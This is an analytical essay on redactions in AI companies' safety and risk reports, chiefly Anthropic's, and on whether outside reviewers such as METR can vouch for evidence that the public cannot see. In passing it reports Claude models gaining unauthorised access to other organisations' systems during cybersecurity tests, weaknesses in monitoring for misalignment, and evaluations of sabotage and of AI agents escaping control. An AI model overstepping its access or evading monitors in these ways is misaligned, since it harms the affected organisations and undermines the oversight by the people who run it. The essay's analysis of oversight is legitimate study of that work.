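The pilot also described some evidence that Anthropic left out altogether. Anthropic wrote that its training had probably discouraged its models from revealing harmful information in their written reasoning, and that it had given further details to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic reads that reasoning for signs of bad intentions, so readers could tell that the missing details concerned a weakness in the evidence, which they could not have learned from a label such as "commercially sensitive".

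In its February 2026 sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave almost the same two grounds and added a footnote with its own label to each redaction. Anthropic's broader risk report for the same month lists one entry in its contents only as "[Appendix redacted]". The next appendix is about protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model, so readers might guess that the missing one also concerns security.

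By then Anthropic also had written rules on redaction. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of voluntary commitments about the safeguards and reports that more capable models need. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, both have a section called "Publication and Redactions". The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists "Redaction scope and transparency" among the changes to the policy since the previous report. Because Anthropic can revise its redaction rules between reports, they bind it less tightly than a statute would, but they at least give outsiders a standard to hold it to.

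### How METR judged the redactions

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the pilot's redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed them on four criteria:

1. Scope: what kind of material the company removed, and how much.
2. Justification: whether METR agreed with the publicly stated reasons.
3. Balance: whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency.
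4. Materiality: whether any redaction mattered to METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

A redaction can do well on the first three and still be material.

METR found that the pilot's redactions were fairly small. They covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ across generations, and the status of internal research. METR agreed that the removed text fell under the two stated grounds, and thought publishing it would have brought little benefit or done harm. It also confirmed that the public version marked every redaction where it occurred. Readers could not have checked this themselves, so METR's confirmation allowed them to be more confident that the unmarked text was complete.

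Two of the redactions were material. One was an estimate of the increase in effective training compute (computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms) from an earlier model to Opus 4. The other contained details of how Opus 4 differed from its successor, Opus 4.1. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this information, and readers were told in the final report that the company had shared it with METR. METR agreed, "based on redacted information shared with us", that the low risk extended to Opus 4.1, so a reader who took the two gaps as signs of bad news would have been wrong.

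METR's March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* applied the same criteria to the five redactions in the report on Opus 4.6. Four were labelled "intellectual property protection". METR considered these labels appropriate overall, but noted that one of the passages contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. The fifth was redacted for "public safety reasons", and METR would have added "operational security".

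These are small corrections, but a reader who sees only the label can't make either distinction. A fact can be commercially sensitive without being intellectual property, for instance because it would help competitors plan or deter customers.

METR thought that publishing any of the five redacted passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it thought Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little harm. The redacted text had no large influence on METR's conclusions, so a reader who ignored the five gaps would have missed very little.

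### Evidence left out without a gap

Anthropic also privately answered more than two dozen of METR's questions about the Opus 4.6 report. Some of the answers changed METR's assessment, although the report had no redaction marks where that information would have gone.

| What Anthropic told METR privately | Effect on METR's view |
|---|---|
| More about a scan for training tasks that reward seeking power | Reduced a significant concern to a minor one |
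| The scan had failed to run on 4% of those tasks | Added some doubt, most of which a human check removed |
| Why the model now refused less safety research | Removed a minor concern |
| Faults in a test of doing suspicious tasks unnoticed | Slightly less worry about that result, slightly more about other experiments |
| How training had changed since Opus 4.5 | Made the earlier model's good behaviour less reassuring |

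The effects went in both directions, and none changed the overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have put this information in the report.

Companies can label a redaction only where they have removed text from a draft. A duty to explain redactions therefore doesn't cover facts they never put in the draft, and it could encourage them to leave out awkward facts from the start to avoid having to justify withholding them.

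The February 2026 risk report shows that a company can also describe hidden evidence inaccurately. In one part, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). Its main evidence was an internal survey of 16 employees on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic wrote that no participant believed the model met this threshold.

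METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the answers behind that sentence. Five employees did not initially choose the lowest answer, "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, but one of the five never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have said that 15 people thought the model unlikely to meet the threshold, some only after a follow-up, and that one had not answered. The lowest answer also covered any probability below 50%, so someone who thought there was a 45% chance that the model met the threshold would have been counted as not believing that it did.

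The miscount involved no redaction, and readers had no sign that anything was wrong. METR (2026), summarizing its original review, says it rated the miscount a significant issue and would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion from the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Anthropic also gave METR unpublished information that pointed towards lower risk. The conclusion therefore deserved more trust than the published argument for it.

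### An incident removed in full

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report, covering the period to 15 July, that disclosed a failure the company could have kept to itself. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms for eleven months. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. The company found no clearly concerning misuse, but raised its assessment of the risk from very low in February to low. The February report had not treated these platforms as a source of risk, so even an unredacted copy would not have revealed the problem.

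The August report also included a review of its section on misalignment, which is when a model acts on aims its makers did not intend. The reviewer was an AI model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic gave it access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or omitted what the company knew, or redacted too much of it.

In a 24-minute review, Claude called the section candid and largely faithful but objected to one redaction. Anthropic had removed a whole incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the model's alignment. Claude wrote that "the public record is poorer for its absence" and argued that the company could have published a more abstract account.

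Claude argued that even a good reason for removing some details did not justify removing the whole incident. A brief description without the sensitive parts would have told readers what kind of event it was and perhaps how the safeguards performed. Readers can't tell whether the missing evidence was worrying or reassuring. An alignment incident sounds like bad news, but it could also have included reassuring evidence, such as a monitor that caught the model quickly.

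Claude's review drew on internal records that few outside reviewers see, and Anthropic published Claude's criticism, which counts in the company's favour. But Anthropic makes Claude, and Claude acknowledged the conflict of interest in assessing reports about its own family of models. Nobody outside the company can check Claude's judgment of the redacted incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worthwhile to address the first two in more detail, but the redacted incident comes third in The Next Web's account.

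In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least as bad as those Anthropic disclosed, but had not expected the company to admit them all. The admissions somewhat improved Mowshowitz's opinion of Anthropic, provided it was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Mowshowitz still rejected several of the arguments in Anthropic's report and found others hard to evaluate from outside. The disclosures therefore raised Mowshowitz's trust in the company's reporting more than trust in its conclusions.

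METR staff later read the internal version of the same section. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They based this on examples missing from the public version. Of the cases in the series, this is the clearest one in which hidden evidence should reduce a reader's trust. It affected trust in the safeguards more than in the overall conclusion, because the reviewers' best guess was still that the risk was low.

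### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August report also described how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because AI that helps build better AI could make progress too fast for safety work to keep up. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as being met when Anthropic sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

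Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". According to Brinsa, METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

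The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out the uncertainty, which mattered because the estimate was so close to the threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that the central estimate was 1.9 and the standard error was 0.3. The chance that the true figure was above 2 would then be about 37%, but a reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" might reasonably have put it close to zero.

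METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. A reader of the public report could therefore have judged the danger correctly but been too confident that the models had not yet reached the threshold.

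In experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, giving a numerical range barely reduced trust in the source, which suggests that Anthropic had little to gain by leaving out the uncertainty about the speed-up. A sentence saying that the speed-up was probably a little under two, but could be more, would have been about as short as the one Anthropic published and probably wouldn't have helped a competitor much more.

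Around the start of November, Anthropic stated in its stock market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment of Anthropic or see the unredacted report, concluded from the public version that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. The listing statement shows why a reader in August would have wanted to know how close the estimate was to the threshold. The August sentence could still have been correct, because research may have sped up in the meantime.

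### Secrets that could speed up rivals

On the same day as its review, METR published a larger study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's work, and in this case the redactions were in METR's own report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said the redacted material was confidential and could help other developers move faster.

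This stated reason could refer to Anthropic's commercial interest in keeping its rivals slower, or to the public's interest, since faster competition may leave less time for safety work. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, cited both commercial sensitivity and the risk of showing other laboratories how to go faster, and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Outsiders can't tell how much each consideration mattered, as with OpenAI's explanation for its omissions from the GPT-4 report.

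The reason is also weak evidence about the question METR was studying. If the hidden details would speed up other developers, Anthropic probably knows something about working faster that they don't, so a reader who believes the reason should think it a little more likely that Anthropic's research has accelerated. But ordinary details of how a company trains its models could also help a rival, whether or not AI was responsible for them.

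Most METR staff on the project judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa's account gives the ranges around that judgment:

| Basis | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same scores under other assumptions about task difficulty | none given | 1.1 to 2.9 |
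| Judgment of most METR staff, using all the evidence | about 2 times | 1.3 to 3 would not have been surprising |

The published scores alone lead to roughly the same central figure as METR's overall judgment. The hidden evidence may matter more for explaining the increase than for estimating that figure. METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October, but outsiders can't see some of the evidence it used to weigh AI against other causes.

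In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes METR to imply that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) That may be right, but METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Readers who assume the missing evidence must be dramatic could end up more confident than the researchers who read it.

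METR could not always say clearly what was missing, because some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information Anthropic wanted to protect. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table described the gaps, but readers still had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", in words Brinsa quotes.

### Unanswered questions from Congress

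Outsiders can also ask a company about what it hasn't published. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, Representative Greg Casar of Texas led a demand for more information. A follow-up letter from his office lists questions that he believed Anthropic had not fully answered. They include which models and test types the company had covered in its review of 141,006 runs, whether anyone had warned it beforehand, and how close one model came to obtaining funds. His office also asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that there were no other incidents.

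Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), dated 9 September, discloses a fourth incident, from January 2026. The first search had relied on AI agents and missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic says the July disclosure omitted the fourth incident because the company did not know about it. Even a truthful company can't give a reason for withholding something it hasn't found. If Anthropic's account is right, a reader would have misjudged the company's honesty by assuming deliberate concealment, or overestimated its ability to search its own records by treating "three incidents" as a complete count.

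Anthropic found the missed transcripts while assembling material to share with METR. This supports the argument for openness that companies can find their own faults when they prepare to answer to someone else. But Anthropic was preparing evidence, and writing a justification for a redaction would not have required anyone to look through those transcripts.

Casar asked about the stated reasons for secrecy, and also for facts that would help people judge the incidents. A member of Congress can publicise an incomplete answer but can't compel a better one with a letter alone. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report and whatever else the company knows. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions in the published version but accepted them as a condition of its release.

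### Why these cases give no base rate

The table lists what is publicly known about each omission. "Not reported" means the published accounts of the case described above give no specific reason for the omission.

| Case | Stated reason | What was hidden | Which way it pointed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, October 2025 | Misuse risk or commercial sensitivity | Compute estimate and differences between models | Lower risk |
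| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, four passages | Intellectual property | Mostly proprietary information | Little effect |
| Same report, one passage | Public safety | Safety and security information | Little effect |
| Same report, private answers | None, as no gap was marked | Details of training and tests | Both ways |
| Staff survey, February 2026 | None, as no gap was marked | One missing answer | Slightly weaker evidence of low risk |
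| Misalignment section, August 2026 | Not reported | A whole incident | Not public |
| Same section | Not reported | Examples bearing on monitoring | Weaker safeguards |
| Research speed, August 2026 | Not reported | Doubt about whether the speed-up exceeded two | Closer to the threshold, perhaps past it |
| METR's acceleration study, November 2026 | Could accelerate other developers | Most of the most informative evidence | Several interpretations |

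METR examined the stated reasons directly in two reviews, and found them broadly accurate and most of the withheld text unimportant. Later omissions were more consequential, and in at least two cases the full version was less reassuring than the public one. The problems came mostly from unmarked omissions, wording that left out doubt, and reasons that might have been true but were too broad.

It would be wrong to turn the table into a percentage because the result would depend on what counts as a case. The four intellectual property labels could count as one case or four, and the private answers as one or five. METR also wrote most of the assessments, so an error in its judgment could affect several rows.

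In the clearest set of results, none of the five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report greatly affected METR's conclusions. Even if those five were a random sample of all AI companies' redactions, the true share that would change a reviewer's conclusions could still be as high as 45% (one-sided 95% confidence limit). All five came from one document by one company, so they were not a random sample.

Anthropic chose to let outsiders read its reports and comment on the redactions. A company with alarming or badly labelled redactions has less reason to do that, so these cases may make the industry look better than it is. They can also make it look worse, because reviewers have more reason to write about a troubling omission than a harmless one, and Anthropic asked Claude to look for excessive redaction.

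There is much less evidence about other developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR information for a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside companies might escape control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, no additional redacted information from any of the four was important to its conclusions. That is mildly reassuring, and it agrees with METR's findings about Anthropic in the same months. But the statement is about what the companies kept out of METR's report, so it doesn't show whether the labels in Google's, Meta's or OpenAI's own safety documents are accurate.

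The apparent change between early and late 2026 has several possible causes. Anthropic may have begun to withhold more important evidence. Its models had also become more capable, so a small doubt could change the conclusion about whether they had crossed a threshold, and more of the evidence may have been useful to rivals. METR also saw much more internal data for its November work than it had in the spring, so some of the difference may be because it could find more.

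## Whether outside reviewers can vouch for evidence the public cannot see

Most of what the public knows about the accuracy of Anthropic's stated reasons for withholding text comes from METR, which read the withheld text. This suggests a fourth view, that trust should depend on checks and hardly at all on explanations. A reader who holds this view gives little weight to a footnote such as "public safety" and asks who has read the hidden evidence and whether they were free to report what they found.

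### Well-placed trust

Onora O'Neill argued for this view in the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2002. She wants trust to be "well-placed", which is close to calibrated. People can place their trust well only if they have evidence they can assess. O'Neill thinks publishing more information often doesn't give them such evidence, because they can't tell which of the information is accurate. She therefore considers deception a greater threat to trust than secrecy.

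O'Neill's remedy is "intelligent accountability", in which institutions explain their work to people with the time and experience to judge it, and those people report their judgement to everyone else. The public then has to assess the judges instead of the work.

When an outside reviewer vouches for a redacted risk report, readers have to judge whether the reviewer is competent, independent and free to speak, rather than whether the company's reason for the redactions is true. This may be easier, because a reviewer can publish its contract terms, funding and past verdicts without revealing anything that would help someone make a toxin. Readers can also apply what they learn about a reviewer to every report it assesses, whereas they have to judge each stated reason separately. And a reviewer can say whether the hidden evidence suggests higher or lower risk, which readers can't learn from the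 company's reason for withholding it, even if that reason is true.

Some of these advantages are smaller than they look. Non-experts can't easily judge a reviewer's competence, and years may pass before any event shows whether the reviewer's verdicts on catastrophic risk were right. Facts about a reviewer's independence can also be confidential. METR (2026) describes a policy that sorts its information into six levels, from public to restricted within the organisation. The policy covers METR's funding and its relationships with AI laboratories, as well as the secrets that companies share. METR publishes a good deal about its funding and these relationships, but an outsider can't confirm that it has published everything relevant.

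### What a redaction statement tells readers

METR now opens its reviews with a redaction summary, which briefly states how far its conclusions depend on material readers can't see. It began giving similar assurances in 2025, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. Lucas Sato of METR listed what that report left out: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. Sato added that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions. Both the list and the assurance are specific enough that someone who has seen the full text could contradict them if they were wrong.

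The Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 made the assurance more formal by stating that no redaction was important except where noted. METR says it noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it calls subjective. Companies removed several interesting details that supported the report's main claims, and METR did not think this required a qualification.

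A clean statement therefore means that METR stands by its conclusions, but a reader who weighs the evidence differently might still have learned something from the missing details. Financial auditors also give "qualified" opinions when they have reservations, but they follow common rules about when to do so, while METR has to set its own threshold.

In October 2026 METR published its approach to working with AI companies, which addresses the more serious risk that a company lets a reviewer publish a favourable verdict but hides that the verdict depends on secret evidence. In its November work on Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on redacted information, so Anthropic could remove evidence but couldn't make a conclusion look better supported in public than it was.

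METR published two such summaries on 5 November. In its review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR says it has described every redaction important to its conclusions. In the summary for its acceleration study, METR gives the same assurance but also warns that most of the best evidence is missing. This difference is encouraging because a statement that changes with the evidence can help readers decide how far to trust a report.

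A redaction summary covers only what the reviewer saw. If a company never shows a reviewer an unfavorable document, the reviewer can truthfully say that none of the redactions mattered.

### From a veto to a desk in the office

The terms on which METR works have changed, and the table shows how much control each arrangement left to the company.

| Arrangement | Could the company block publication? | What could it redact? |
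|---|---|---|
| Certain earlier evaluations | Yes, METR needed its approval | Anything it made a condition of approval |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | No, but it could withdraw silently beforehand | Any non-public information about itself |
| Acceleration study, November 2026 | No, METR controlled its conclusions | Any non-public information |
| Embedded team, announced October 2026 | No, according to Anthropic | Sensitive information in set categories, as judged by Anthropic |

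A reviewer's approval is nearly worthless as evidence if the company under review can veto publication. Readers then see only the favorable reviews and can't tell how many unfavorable ones were blocked.

The Frontier Risk Report removed the veto, but the option to withdraw silently could have a similar effect. METR let each company leave without explanation at any time before it approved the release of its non-public information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed to the end, but readers can't tell whether another company joined and left after seeing its private results. METR says it offered this option because its work depends on good relations with companies.

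METR's relations with the companies also influenced what it wrote. It set "a relatively high bar" for challenging redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR's account suggests that it might have kept some of these claims if it had not needed the companies' cooperation, although leaving out weak and marginal claims is also ordinary good editing. METR says it stands by its conclusions despite these pressures.

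The arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October gives METR much more access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic says it can't veto their findings. It can require redactions only within predefined categories of sensitive information, but it decides whether something belongs in a category.

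Limiting redactions to certain categories is stricter than letting a company remove anything non-public, but how much stricter depends on how broad the categories are. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish some information because it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". A reviewer needs compute and training information to judge whether AI is speeding up a company's research. If the categories follow this description, Anthropic could apply them honestly and still remove most of the evidence on that subject.

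### A review with most of its best evidence missing

The November study of Anthropic's acceleration is the hardest test so far of whether a reviewer can stand in for the public. METR had unusually good access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the project for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

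The redactions that left the public relying on METR's judgement covered important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Readers have to rely partly on METR's judgment because its published figures disagree. METR's main estimate, 1.9 times the earlier rate, came from Anthropic's models alone, scored on a combined index of AI tests. Bot Mutiny reports that the figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models to such tests less than other developers do. Most of the METR staff involved still settled on about twice the earlier rate, partly because of evidence they could not publish. Readers who find 1.4 more convincing can't examine that evidence.

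But publishing everything would not have settled how much of the acceleration was due to AI. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about this, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause, according to Brinsa. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, since people can work faster without the company's models improving at the same rate. Full publication would have let more experts debate the evidence, which is valuable, but they might well have remained as uncertain as METR.

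Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. This is some reason to think METR did not badly misread the data, but it is not independent confirmation, because both had access to the same company's records. It is also unclear which conclusions would have suited Anthropic, since rapid progress may attract investors but alarm regulators.

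Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, so there was no finding to redact, and no rule about redactions would cover the change. METR disclosed it, so readers know that this review does not support any claim Anthropic makes about that division.

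### Gyges's case against METR

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, too small, financially entangled with it and unable to make it do anything. The essay responds to a September commitment by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to give embedded evaluators such as METR employee-like access. Amodei compared these evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks.

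METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

METR's published policy is to try to remove conflicts of interest and to disclose any that remain in its assessments of companies. In the acceleration study, it disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. Readers who know about a conflict can allow for it, but nobody knows how much they should allow. Friendships are harder to allow for than job offers, because they may affect how generously a reviewer interprets an ambiguous result.

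Gyges contrasts METR's roughly 35 employees with Anthropic's thousands. This is a strong objection to the idea that METR could watch everything Anthropic does, but a weaker one to reviews of a particular claim, because a small team found that Anthropic's claim of "not yet by a factor of 2" had left out important doubts. METR can also grow, and its *Updates* record commitments of about $71 million from funders in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, so METR does not have to do everything.

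The financial objection is that METR accepts free tokens from AI companies, though it refuses their cash. Tokens are the units in which the companies sell use of their models. Gyges is sure that METR would never resell the tokens but points out that they are worth a great deal of money. METR says it uses them for evaluations, research and engineering.

The other part concerns donors. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a programme that Coefficient Giving funded at RAND, a research organisation. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof. Donors who own part of Anthropic could gain from a reassuring review, which is a reason for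 scrutiny but doesn't show that any donor has influenced METR's findings.

Outside reviewers' lack of legal authority may be the hardest objection to answer, though Gyges calls it the least important. Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, and METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Removing a reviewer it had publicly welcomed would hurt Anthropic, but perhaps less than a damning report would. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors, could at least decide in place of management whether to commission a review. According to Mowshowitz, the trust had the power to request an outside review of the August risk report but had not used it.

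METR's record is a partial test of these objections. Its *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. METR agreed each time that the risk was low or very low, but its criticism was often severe. In May 2026 it wrote that one section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR published its original review and an updated one and explained the differences, so readers can see what changed after METR shared its criticisms with the company. In November it said Anthropic might already have crossed Anthropic's own warning threshold.

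Those published criticisms make it unlikely that METR was only there to make Anthropic look good. But METR has so far agreed with Anthropic's overall verdict all five times, so the record doesn't show whether it would announce that a model was too dangerous. Anthropic may have been right each time, or METR may be willing to criticise an argument but reluctant to reject a conclusion.

Research on pollution audits suggests that Gyges is right to care about how reviewers get their work. In 2013 the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues published a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Those auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. These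 auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

Unlike the old Gujarat auditors, METR takes no fee, but Anthropic still chose it. A second inspector can check a pollution audit by measuring the smoke from the chimney again. Rechecking a risk report is much harder because a second reviewer needs Anthropic's permission to see the evidence.

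### Checking without a standard

Even a perfectly independent reviewer would have difficulty verifying that an AI system is safe, according to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), which gives Cotra's personal views, not METR's. An auditor compares a company's accounts with settled accounting rules, but nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish results from alignment tests, but training may simply have taught their models to do well on them. Companies also don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. Cotra therefore thinks it is too early for so much talk of "verifying" and "auditing".

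Experts still disagree about the right method, which is a problem for the view that checks can replace openness. If they agreed, the public would need to know only that a competent reviewer had applied that method. For now, a reviewer's verdict depends on judgements that other experts might dispute, and they need to see the evidence to do so. Cotra argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement.

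According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, warned in October that results are difficult to compare when evaluators use inconsistent methods. Solaiman also warned that repeating a test may require access to the model's weights. Testing a model alone can also miss the effect of the software around it, which may let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Two careful, unbiased reviewers could therefore reach different verdicts on the same company.

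METR's approach partly meets Cotra's demand. METR lists the important evidence it could not discuss, so other experts can at least argue about whether that kind of evidence could support the conclusion, but they can't check the evidence itself for mistakes.

### Judges and legislators who read secrets

Governments have long allowed a few people to inspect secrets on behalf of everyone else. In the United States, a judge in a freedom-of-information case can read a disputed document in private and order its release if the law doesn't permit the agency to withhold it. The agency often has to file an index describing each withheld document and giving its reason for withholding it. The judge can therefore examine both the stated reason, which is the kind of evidence an AI company offers, and the document itself, which is the kind an outside reviewer sees.

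Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members come from both houses of Parliament, is in a position closer to METR's. It examines secret material from the intelligence agencies and reports to Parliament. The Prime Minister can require it to leave out material that would harm the agencies' work, but under the Justice and Security Act 2013 the committee must then state that it has left something out. METR has the right to disclose redactions too, and it can also say whether its findings depended on the missing material.

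The main difference is that METR has less power over the organisation it reviews. A judge can overrule an agency, but Anthropic can overrule METR on a redaction. Gyges rejects Amodei's comparison because a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor. METR does have one advantage over bank supervisors in the United States, who generally keep their findings about individual banks confidential. Those supervisors protect the public by making banks change their behaviour, but they give customers little direct help in deciding which bank to trust.

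Legal authority doesn't guarantee a good check either. Judges have less expertise in national security than the agencies do, and often defer to them. They also depend on what the agencies tell them. In 2009 a judge on the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court found that the NSA had repeatedly given the court inaccurate descriptions of how it searched Americans' phone records. METR's technical staff might notice a misleading account of an AI system sooner than a judge would, but they have less power to act on it.

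A legislature could combine the two by obtaining the evidence and hiring experts to read it. In November 2026 a UK committee requested the full report. If the committee received the hidden evidence, people who do not depend on Anthropic for future access could judge whether METR described it fairly. They would still have to decide how much to tell the public, and would probably hear the same arguments that disclosure could help rival developers. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic has promised a proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence, with a target date of 15 December 2026.

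### Telling a strong review from a weak one

Outside review improves calibration only if people trust good reviewers more than bad ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 risk reports are sound. A strict reviewer and a lenient reviewer both approve 95% of the sound reports, but the strict one approves 30% of the unsound reports and the lenient one approves 85%.

| | Sound reports approved | Unsound reports approved | Chance that an approved report is sound |
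|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reviewer | 76 | 6 | 93% |
| Lenient reviewer | 76 | 17 | 82% |
| Readers can't tell which reviewer it was | 152 of 160 | 23 of 40 | 87% |

The lenient reviewer's approval barely raises confidence above readers' initial 80%. If readers can't tell the reviewers apart, they trust the strict one too little and the lenient one too much. Companies would then have a reason to choose lenient reviewers, whose approval earns the same public credit with less risk of a bad verdict.

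No published experiment seems to have tested whether the public can make this distinction for AI safety reviews. Such a test would need to vary the reviewer's access, independence and right to publish, and measure whether trust in the report changed to match. The risk is that people respond to the words "independent review" alone, as some people respond to a reason that explains nothing.

News coverage can obscure the distinction. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) attributes the November study to "an independent monitoring group". The phrase is fair, but readers can't tell from it whether Anthropic redacted nothing or nearly everything. For that, they need METR's own redaction summary.

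Myrick's experiments on military operations suggest that people listen to outside experts' judgements about secrecy. But Myrick did not compare those experts with others who were less independent or had seen less of the evidence.
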